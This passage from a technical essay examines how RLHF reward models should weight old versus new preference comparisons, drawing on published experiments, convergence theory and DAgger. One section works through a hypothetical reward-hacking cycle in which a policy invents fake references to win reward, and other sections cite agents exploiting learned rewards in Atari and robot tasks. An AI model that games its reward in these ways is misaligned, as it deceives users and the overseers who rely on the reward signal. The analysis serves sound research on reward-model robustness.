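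The batches were also very small, with about half as many comparisons as Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Small batches make pooling attractive because noise is then a bigger problem than bias. By the break-even formula with σ = 1, pooling 3,000 old pairs with 1,000 new ones helps as long as b is below 0.037. For the 96,000 old and 22,000 recent comparisons that Anthropic had in 2022, the limit is 0.0075. A drift that did no harm in the simulation could therefore make pooling a mistake at a company with far more labels.

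Wolf and colleagues compared only three rules, and none of them kept all the data at reduced weight. Their results support keeping old comparisons when labels are scarce and standards are stable, but do not establish the best ratio of old to new data.

### What developers have disclosed

The oldest detailed example is Anthropic's early assistant, for which Bai and colleagues mixed each new set of comparisons with the existing ones and retrained. The updated policies were clearly better, but they had also used about 20% more data and improved training settings. To isolate the effect of fresh data, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage. The other used a reward model trained on the same number, split evenly between the first stage, the second stage and the weekly updated models.

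Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so replacing two thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones helped when the total number stayed the same. The even split also gave the newest group a third of the weight, compared with 19% if the groups were simply pooled. But the team didn't test the newest data alone or any other split, so the experiment can't show which ratio is best. The two policies also trained on different prompts, because the team drew many of them from the comparisons.

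Another experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that large reward models are less sensitive to the ratio than small ones. They mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000. The two kinds of label often conflict, since a flat refusal may win on harmlessness and lose on helpfulness. Reward models trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other. When trained on both, larger models' accuracy depended less on the proportions. When the team raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

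A likely reason is that a large model can infer from the prompt which standard applies, just as Meta's 70-billion-parameter reward model may have distinguished old responses from new ones.

Meta also kept old data in use. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 went through six rounds, and each round's reward model was trained on all the preference data available at the time. The team discarded pairs of similar quality and kept those in which annotators had marked one response "better" or "significantly better". For DPO, however, it used mainly the latest batches, so that the responses would be closer to those of the policy it was training.

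Treating the two models differently makes sense because DPO gains little from responses that the policy no longer gives, while a reward model has to rank a wide range of responses and can still learn from correctly labelled old pairs. Meta considered the full pool workable but published no comparison with a weighted one, so it is unclear which works better.

More recent reports describe a variety of approaches.

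- **Accumulation.** *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) trains reward models for images and text in rounds. In each round, the previous reward model helps to clean a new set of public comparisons, and the team adds the result to the previous training set. Nie and colleagues also added each new batch to the earlier ones.
- **A fixed set.** NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs from public and in-house sources. They include 10,000 pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 40,000 from HelpSteer3.
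- **Stages.** For *Command A* (2025), Cohere first trained its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality samples, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. It then trained on about 350,000 high-quality samples with a much lower learning rate.

Instead of choosing a mixing ratio, a team could train in stages, as Cohere did, because the data a model sees last can override some of what it learned earlier. Cohere sorted its data by quality, but a team could sort by age and finish on the newest round. Singh and colleagues' judges, which trained on responses from weaker models before those from stronger ones, give this idea some support. The influence of the old data would then depend on each stage's learning rate and length, which are harder to interpret than a share of the weight. Cohere also avoided a second pass over the same data because its reward models memorised the pairs and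 their performance collapsed.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) compares old and new data directly, using machine-made labels. The early set contains pairs from the first iteration, labelled by the original reward model. The newer set contrasts responses from before and after a policy update. Training the reward model only on the newer set made it slightly less accurate, but affected the resulting policy less. The team hypothesizes that early data help prevent forgetting but are less useful for following the change in responses. However, the two sets also differed in how they were labelled.

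None of these reports mentions an explicit discount for older rounds. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and collection methods. The balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is also unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether leading companies still pool data from all rounds.

### Ratios of on-policy to off-policy data

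In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested mixing ratios more carefully for DPO, using two 8-billion-parameter models, one Tulu and one Llama. For each prompt, the off-policy pair came from a public dataset, and the on-policy pair was the best and worst of several responses from the starting model, as ranked by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the models on the same number of pairs for every method, in one pass. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

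| Model and dataset | Off-policy only | On-policy only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mixture scored highest in every row of the table. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points over single-source training matches the average for Tulu alone, while the same calculation for Llama gives about 3 points. When Li and Khashabi varied the ratio on UltraFeedback, an equal split worked best for both models.

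The best source also depended on the task, so a single ratio for all topics is a compromise here too. For Llama, on-policy data led by 5.7 points on maths prompts and 7.0 on coding, but trailed by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on recommendations.

*AIR* (2025) found a similar advantage for mixing, also with DPO and a Tulu model. Pairing one on-policy response with each of four responses from other models beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. All the strategies used four pairs per instruction with the same spread of quality differences.

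These results don't establish that half and half is a good ratio of old to new comparisons for a reward model. Both studies trained policies directly, and a policy can benefit from good responses that it wouldn't have written itself. UltraFeedback includes answers from GPT-4, whereas a team's old comparisons usually contain answers from weaker versions of its own model. Response quality seems to explain part of Li and Khashabi's gain. When they raised Llama's sampling temperature to get more varied responses, both quality and win rates fell. Mixing in only the best 40% of the off-policy pairs improved the results further.

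The studies also involved no label drift. In the earlier calculation, equal shares of old and new pairs are ideal at b = 0.03, but at b = 0.1 they give an error of 0.0028, nearly three times the error from the new pairs alone.

The pairs in *AIR* suggest that reward-model developers could try asking judges to compare some old responses with new ones for the same prompt. This would show directly whether the policy has improved, and would put both sets of responses on a common scale. If an old comparison shows that A beats B, and a new one for the same prompt shows that C beats D, neither label shows whether C is better than A. No mixing ratio can supply that information, so the reward model has to infer it from other prompts. Meta's practice of pairing responses from two different models may provide some comparisons between old and new responses, if the models come from different rounds.

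### The cost of a growing pool

If every round adds a batch of the same size, a team that pools all its data trains the reward model on k batches in round k. That adds up to k(k + 1)/2 batches over the first k rounds, compared with k for a team that trains only on the latest batch. The total is 10 batches instead of 4 after four rounds, and 105 instead of 14 after 14 rounds.

A large developer would still spend much less on this training than on labels. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Llama 3's examples averaged about 1,040 tokens, including the earlier conversation, so a comparison has about 2,080 if the reward model reads the two responses separately. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 9 × 10^14 operations per comparison, which takes a little over two seconds on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. One pass over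 a million comparisons would take about 600 chip-hours, or about $1,800 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Lambert's example of a small labelling contract costs about $500,000.

Developers can reduce compute further by processing the shared conversation only once. Meta put the prompt and all its responses in one sequence, which made training more efficient without lowering accuracy. For comparisons of average length, this would save roughly a third of the tokens.

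Reward-model training probably also used a small share of the compute in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. A full run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 chip. Even in the last round, the reward model trained on at most 4,000 comparisons, five times each, while the much larger policy trained for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry over old information without retraining on old pairs. They trained one reward model per round on that round's data, then averaged either the models' scores or their parameters. With 70 million parameters, neither method clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores came close to concatenation by the fourth round, as did using the lowest score from any model. Both score-based methods require running every past reward model on each response during policy training, so they may not save computing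 time overall.

Pooling old and new comparisons takes much more compute when retraining is frequent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents online RLHF as a loop that refits the reward model to all the data so far after every new comparison. Followed literally, this loop would need about 5,000 times as much training for 10,000 comparisons as a single pass over them. A team that refits to all its data after every 64 comparisons, the update interval Asghari and colleagues used, would need about 1,560 times as much as a single pass by the time it had 200,000. At that pace, it would have to replay a small sample of the old data or use one-pass updates. A team that retrains once a week or once a month can keep every comparison in training and give the old ones less weight.

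## What is lost when old comparisons are discounted

The calculation of the best mixing ratio counts errors only on the current policy's responses, and it treats those responses as fixed. But during training the policy tries responses outside the newest batch, and the reward model affects which responses appear in the next one. Discounting old comparisons can therefore cause harm that the calculation omits. An exploit that judges have already corrected may return, or successive reward models may swing between opposite errors.

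### Failures that only old comparisons show

Later batches often contain fewer bad answers. As Llama 2 improved, for example, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as nearly tied. A reward model trained mostly on such batches learns to separate good answers from slightly better ones but gets little training on bad ones.

The reward model still has to score bad responses. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a reward model must be accurate on behaviour the agent has never shown. Otherwise it can't steer the agent towards good behaviour the agent hasn't tried, or away from bad behaviour. Accuracy on bad responses matters even more if developers restart the policy from the same initial model every round, because that model still makes the old mistakes.

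The closest experimental evidence comes from McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model alongside an agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. The preference labels came from the true reward, with Bradley-Terry noise.

The team varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of data collection, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, the team trained ten reward models and five new agents per reward model. When the first agent trained longer, it did better, but the new agents did worse.

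In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, nearly all the clips showed high-reward behaviour, while one from the 1-million-step setting covered the whole range of rewards. McKinney and colleagues suggest that datasets like the first contain too few comparisons from the transition between bad and good behaviour, so the reward model guides an untrained agent poorly. This is a hypothesis, since they did not add low-reward comparisons back to see whether the new agents recovered. The effect did not clearly appear in their small tabular environments.

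Discounting by age would shift a dataset in the same direction if the early comparisons contain most of the bad behaviour. Averaging several reward models might offset some of the loss. In a tabular task where the agent had to stay in one of two rooms, the data rarely showed the other room, and single reward models sometimes wrongly gave it high scores. Some new agents then earned almost nothing. When five reward models were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the original one.

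Leike and colleagues show a similar failure from the Atari experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018). A new agent trained against a frozen reward model got steadily higher scores from it while its actual game score fell sharply. The reward model came from the best of several runs, so it had worked well for the agent trained alongside it. Keeping every old comparison might not have prevented this, because the original agent may never have found the exploit the new agent used.

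Accuracy on held-out comparisons can hide such gaps. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the reward model | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
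| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and few showed a spoon behind the person's head. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth. The two rules nearly always agreed on the recorded attempts. During training, the robot scored even higher by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

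If the new policy no longer makes a certain mistake, new held-out comparisons can't show whether the reward model still penalises it. This is a problem for teams that use the reward model's loss on those comparisons to choose the ratio of old to new training comparisons. A second test set of old failures would show whether the penalty remains, provided that judges still agree with the labels.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

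Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, express coverage as the largest ratio

C = max π(y | x) / π_data(y | x),

where π is the policy being judged and π_data is the policy that produced the comparisons. A large C means that the policy often gives some response that the comparisons rarely show.

Suppose a reward model overrates one bad response by 10 points and is exactly right about all the others. If the data policy gives that response once in 10,000 attempts, the mean squared error on the data policy's responses is 0.01. If the trained policy gives it half the time, C is 5,000 and the mean squared error on the trained policy's responses is 50.

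Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a reward model and a KL penalty falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times

C · √(mean squared error on the data).

Here C only has to cover policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, the model developers measure the penalty from. If scores never exceed R in absolute value, that limit is 2R/β. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100, which still allows very large ratios, so the bound is useful only if C happens to be reasonably small.

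The theorem assumes that the reference model also produced the comparisons, so which round is most valuable depends on the choice of reference. If developers measure the KL penalty from the starting model in every round, only the first batch satisfies the assumption, and an age discount gives it the least weight. If they measure it from the latest policy, as Ackermann and colleagues do, the newest batch satisfies the assumption. A team that discounts heavily by age therefore has a reason to update the KL reference to the latest policy as well. Song and colleagues analyse a single round, so they do not test this.

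DPO needs broader coverage because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has three possible responses. The reference model produces only two of them. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for those two are each just 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, their probabilities then add up to e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. The other 9.5% goes to the third response, however bad it is. A KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses would prevent this, because the reference model never produces the third response.

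Adding such a penalty to DPO requires fresh responses but no new labels. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues found that the penalty raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Unlabelled responses can make up for some missing coverage by keeping the policy away from regions without data, but the policy can't learn from them which responses in those regions are good.

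### An exploit that returns

Suppose judges like answers with real references and dislike invented ones, and the starting model never invents any. Each round, the developers train a new reward model from a language model, using only the latest batch of comparisons.

1. In round 1, the comparisons contain only genuine references. The reward model learns that references add one point, and the policy learns to earn that point by inventing them.
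2. In round 2, half of the responses contain invented references. Judges prefer the answer without them 88% of the time. The new reward model scores such answers two points lower, and the policy stops inventing references.
3. In round 3, the new batch contains no invented references, and the developers have dropped the round 2 comparisons. The reward model again learns that references add one point, and the policy goes back to inventing them.
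4. In round 4, the exploit is back in the new batch, and judges have to correct it again.

Discounting old comparisons delays the return of an old exploit but doesn't prevent it. Suppose round 2 had 10,000 comparisons, and 5,000 of them paired an answer with invented references against one without them. If each round multiplies the weight of old comparisons by γ, then after j more rounds without the exploit, those pairs have the same total weight as 5,000γ^j new ones. If the reward model needs the equivalent of 50 new comparisons to keep penalising invented references, the protection lasts about 4 rounds at γ = 0.3, 13 at γ = 0.7 and 90 at γ = 0.95.

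Exempting 200 of those pairs from the discount would keep the protection indefinitely and use 2% of one batch. The developers would have to know about the exploit to choose the pairs, and they would have to recheck the labels if the guidelines changed. Continuing to train the previous reward model might also help, because nothing in the round 3 batch contradicts the penalty it has already learned.

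The experiments described here provide no direct evidence of such a cycle, because none follows an exploit through its correction, the removal of its comparisons and its return. Wolf and colleagues' latest-round rule did well without old comparisons, which is some evidence that cycles are not inevitable. But a particular exploit could return even if the average score is good.

There is evidence that training on new preferences can weaken old ones. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of preferences and then on another, without replaying the first. They measured the margin, which is how much more strongly the trained model prefers the chosen response over the rejected one than the original model does. Training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, from 0.731 to 0.228.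 In the opposite order, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6%. On a different safety dataset, however, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9 after helpfulness training.

These policies kept what they had learned unless later training changed it. A new reward model trained only on the latest batch could lose more, because its training leaves out the old comparisons entirely. To test directly whether exploits return, researchers could plant one in an early policy, use a gold reward model to penalise it, and run six or more rounds with and without the comparisons that corrected it.

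### When the reward model changes its own data

The returning exploit is part of a loop in which the reward model changes the policy and the policy produces the next reward model's training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and so charges them more interest, which makes the default more likely.

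Let D(θ) be the data that appear after developers deploy a model with parameters θ. Retraining on the latest data alone gives

θ_(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes returns the same parameters. Its predictions are then the best available for that data, but it may not be the best model overall, since another model might do even better on the data that other model causes.

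Retraining does not always reach a stable point. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a single number, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. Predicting 1 causes an outcome of 0, so the next model predicts 0. That causes an outcome of 1, so the model after that predicts 1 again, and the predictions alternate forever.

The earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve can behave in the same way. Training on comparisons of short responses made the reward model score longer responses higher, and training on comparisons of long ones made it score shorter responses higher. If the policy follows each new reward model, and each reward model is trained only on the latest batch, the policy alternates between short and long responses indefinitely. Pooling the two kinds of batch stops this, because the fitted slope is then zero,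 which is the true slope at 300 words, where the reward peaks.

With enough data, the same parameters fit every batch of comparisons best unless the reward model is misspecified or the data leave gaps. The loop matters only in those two cases.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on the latest data converges to a single stable point if

εβ/μ < 1.

Here ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters, β (not the KL coefficient) limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Data that respond weakly to the parameters and a strongly curved loss therefore favour convergence.

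### A loop with one parameter

A simpler version shows what old data contribute. Suppose the reward model has one parameter, θ, measured from its stable value. The data that result from θ_t are best fit by aθ_t, where a is the slope of the response. If a is negative, the data overcorrect, as in the response-length example. If a is positive, each error leads to another in the same direction.

With a squared loss, the model fitted to several rounds is the weighted average of their best fits. Let S_t be the total weight after t rounds, with the newest round at weight 1. The current model already averages the earlier rounds, so the newest one moves it a fraction 1/S_t of the way to its own best fit:

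θ_(t+1) = θ_t + (aθ_t − θ_t)/S_t = θ_t · [1 + (a − 1)/S_t].

The weighting rule determines S_t and therefore which slopes converge.

- **Latest round only.** S_t is 1, so every round multiplies the error by a. It shrinks only if a is between −1 and 1.
- **Discount γ per round.** S_t approaches 1/(1 − γ), so the multiplier approaches γ + (1 − γ)a. The error shrinks if a is between −(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) and 1. At γ = 0.5, the lower limit is −3.
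- **Equal weights.** S_t is t, so each new round moves the model less than the one before. The error shrinks for any a below 1, but only at the rate t^(a − 1).

The table starts each loop with an error of 1.

| Model | a = −2, latest only | a = −2, γ = 0.5 | a = −2, equal weights | a = 0.9, latest only | a = 0.9, γ = 0.5 | a = 0.9, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
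| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 4 | −8 | −1.43 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 10 | −512 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

At a = −2, retraining on only the latest round doubles the error each time and reverses its sign. Including old data damps these swings. With equal weights, the fourth model's error is exactly zero because a is a whole number, but even at a = −2.1 the fifth model's error is below 0.01 in size. At a = −2, a discount of 0.3 would give old data too little weight, since the error's multiplier would approach −1.1 and the swings would keep growing.

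At a = 0.9, including old data increases the error. After 100 models, the error is 0.00003 with the latest round only, 0.006 with the discount and 0.59 with equal weights. The error with equal weights falls as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

None of the three rules helps if a is above 1. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) gives an example of a control problem that follows the same equation with equal weights. With a slope of 10 and a starting value of 1, the next values are 10, 55 and 220, even though the best policy, at zero, was always available.

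The simplified loop assumes equal batches with unlimited data, no label drift, and a response that depends only on the latest model and is proportional to its error. With the log loss, the fit to several rounds is only roughly the average of their best fits. A real reward model also has many parameters, and some directions may overcorrect while others respond slowly. A single discount would then be too short for the directions that overcorrect and too long for the slow ones.

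A team could still look for overcorrection in traits that it can measure. Suppose it retrains on the latest round alone, and the average response length over four rounds is 200, 400, 240 and 368 words. The changes are +200, −160 and +128, each −0.8 times the one before, so a is about −0.8. The discount that brings the long-run multiplier to zero is

γ = a/(a − 1),

or 0.44 in this case. Four rounds give only a rough estimate, and a change in prompts or guidelines could produce the same pattern.

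### Training on several deployments

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied retraining on mixtures of past rounds for more general models. They define a quantity similar to εβ/μ that uses a different measure of how far the data move. Retraining on the latest round alone is guaranteed to converge only when this quantity is below 1. Averaging the last two rounds raises the limit to about 1.155, under slightly stronger assumptions. The proof also covers longer averages, but two rounds gave the best limit.

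Under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, there are problems where the error shrinks no faster than by a factor of εβ/(2μ) per round, however developers weight past data. Old data can therefore at best halve the worst-case factor of εβ/μ, and no weighting can guarantee convergence when εβ/μ is above 2.

Khorsandi and colleagues measured how much a model's loss shifted after each deployment in a credit-scoring simulation where some applicants changed their features in response to the model. Training on the last two rounds instead of one nearly halved this shift in the early rounds. Longer windows reduced it further, but using half the history was almost as good as using all of it. The team takes this as a sign of faster convergence, but a longer memory can make early changes smaller while slowing convergence, as it does in the one-parameter loop at a = 0.9.

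Users may also take time to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that depends on both the current policy and its own previous state. Its method, Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining, deploys the same policy k times and then retrains on samples from all k deployments. Each deployment supplies v times as many samples as the one before. In the main experiments, k = 3 and v = 1.1, so the deployments supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the samples, from oldest to newest.

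The test of the mixed method used a grid world where one agent proposed moves and a second agent, which adapted gradually, could override them. Over 20 trials, the mixed method settled faster than retraining after every deployment, and faster than waiting for three deployments and using only the last. It used more samples at each retraining, which probably partly explains why it settled faster. Varying v from 1.1 to 1.8 made little difference.

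This is good evidence for pooling data while an environment adjusts to one policy, but it has little bearing on whether to keep data from earlier policies. The method mixes only samples from deployments of the current policy and starts a new set after each update. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be to collect comparisons from the same model for three weeks, then train on all of them with slightly more weight on the last week's.

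### The case for aggregation in DAgger

A better-known argument for keeping data from earlier policies comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions. If the learner trains only on situations the expert met, one mistake can lead it to an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. Over T steps, an error rate of e on the expert's situations can result in as many as T²e disagreements with the expert. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 1,000 disagreements, compared with about 1 if the learner has the same error rate on the situations it meets itself.

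*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get the second result. In each round, the current policy acts, the expert labels the situations the policy encountered, and the next policy trains on the data from all rounds so far.

The proof compares the sequence of policies with the best single policy in hindsight. Training on all the data so far keeps the sequence's average loss over N rounds close to that policy's average loss, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/N when the loss is strongly convex. Each policy's loss in the sequence is measured on the situations it caused, so at least one of them must do about as well on its own situations as the best single policy does on average.

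Perdomo and colleagues' alternating example shows why training on the latest round alone is not enough. Predicting 1 and 0 in turn gives a squared loss of 1 every time, while always predicting 0.5 would give 0.25 on the same outcomes. If the model averages all the outcomes so far, its predictions (1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, ...) approach 0.5, the best prediction available.

DAgger's proof works for any no-regret method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice, so it does not require developers to store old data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) makes the same point and notes that people often train complex policies by gradient descent on each new batch. DAgger's theory therefore supports updates that limit the effect of any one batch, whether information from earlier batches is kept in stored comparisons or in the model's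 parameters.

The guarantee also covers some policy in the sequence, but not necessarily the last one, which developers would normally deploy. In Cheng and Boots's example with a slope of 10, the first policy is the best and each later one is worse. They prove that the last policy converges if a bound on the strength of the response is below 1. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) restates their result. If λ is the bound, the excess loss after n rounds falls at least as fast as n^(−2(1 − λ)), which is the square of the rate in the one-parameter loop.

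### Why the proofs do not carry over to neural reward models

Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong convexity, retraining on the latest data can alternate between models forever, even if the data respond very weakly to the model. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. Khorsandi and colleagues require strong convexity only in the model's predictions, which is a more realistic condition for neural networks. But the curvature of the log loss is close to zero when score gaps are large. If gaps can reach 5, the curvature falls to 0.0066, and their theorem would guarantee convergence only if the data respond extremely weakly.

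Rank and colleagues' proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the deployed policy visits every state and action the improved policy would visit, which is another coverage condition. Their agent observes rewards directly rather than learning them from comparisons.

In DAgger, an expert gives the correct action in every situation, and the learner trains directly on those labels. In RLHF, a comparison shows only which of two responses is better, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores, which draws it towards responses that the reward model overrates. A small average error in the reward model on one round's responses therefore does not guarantee a small error on the responses the policy gives after its next training run.
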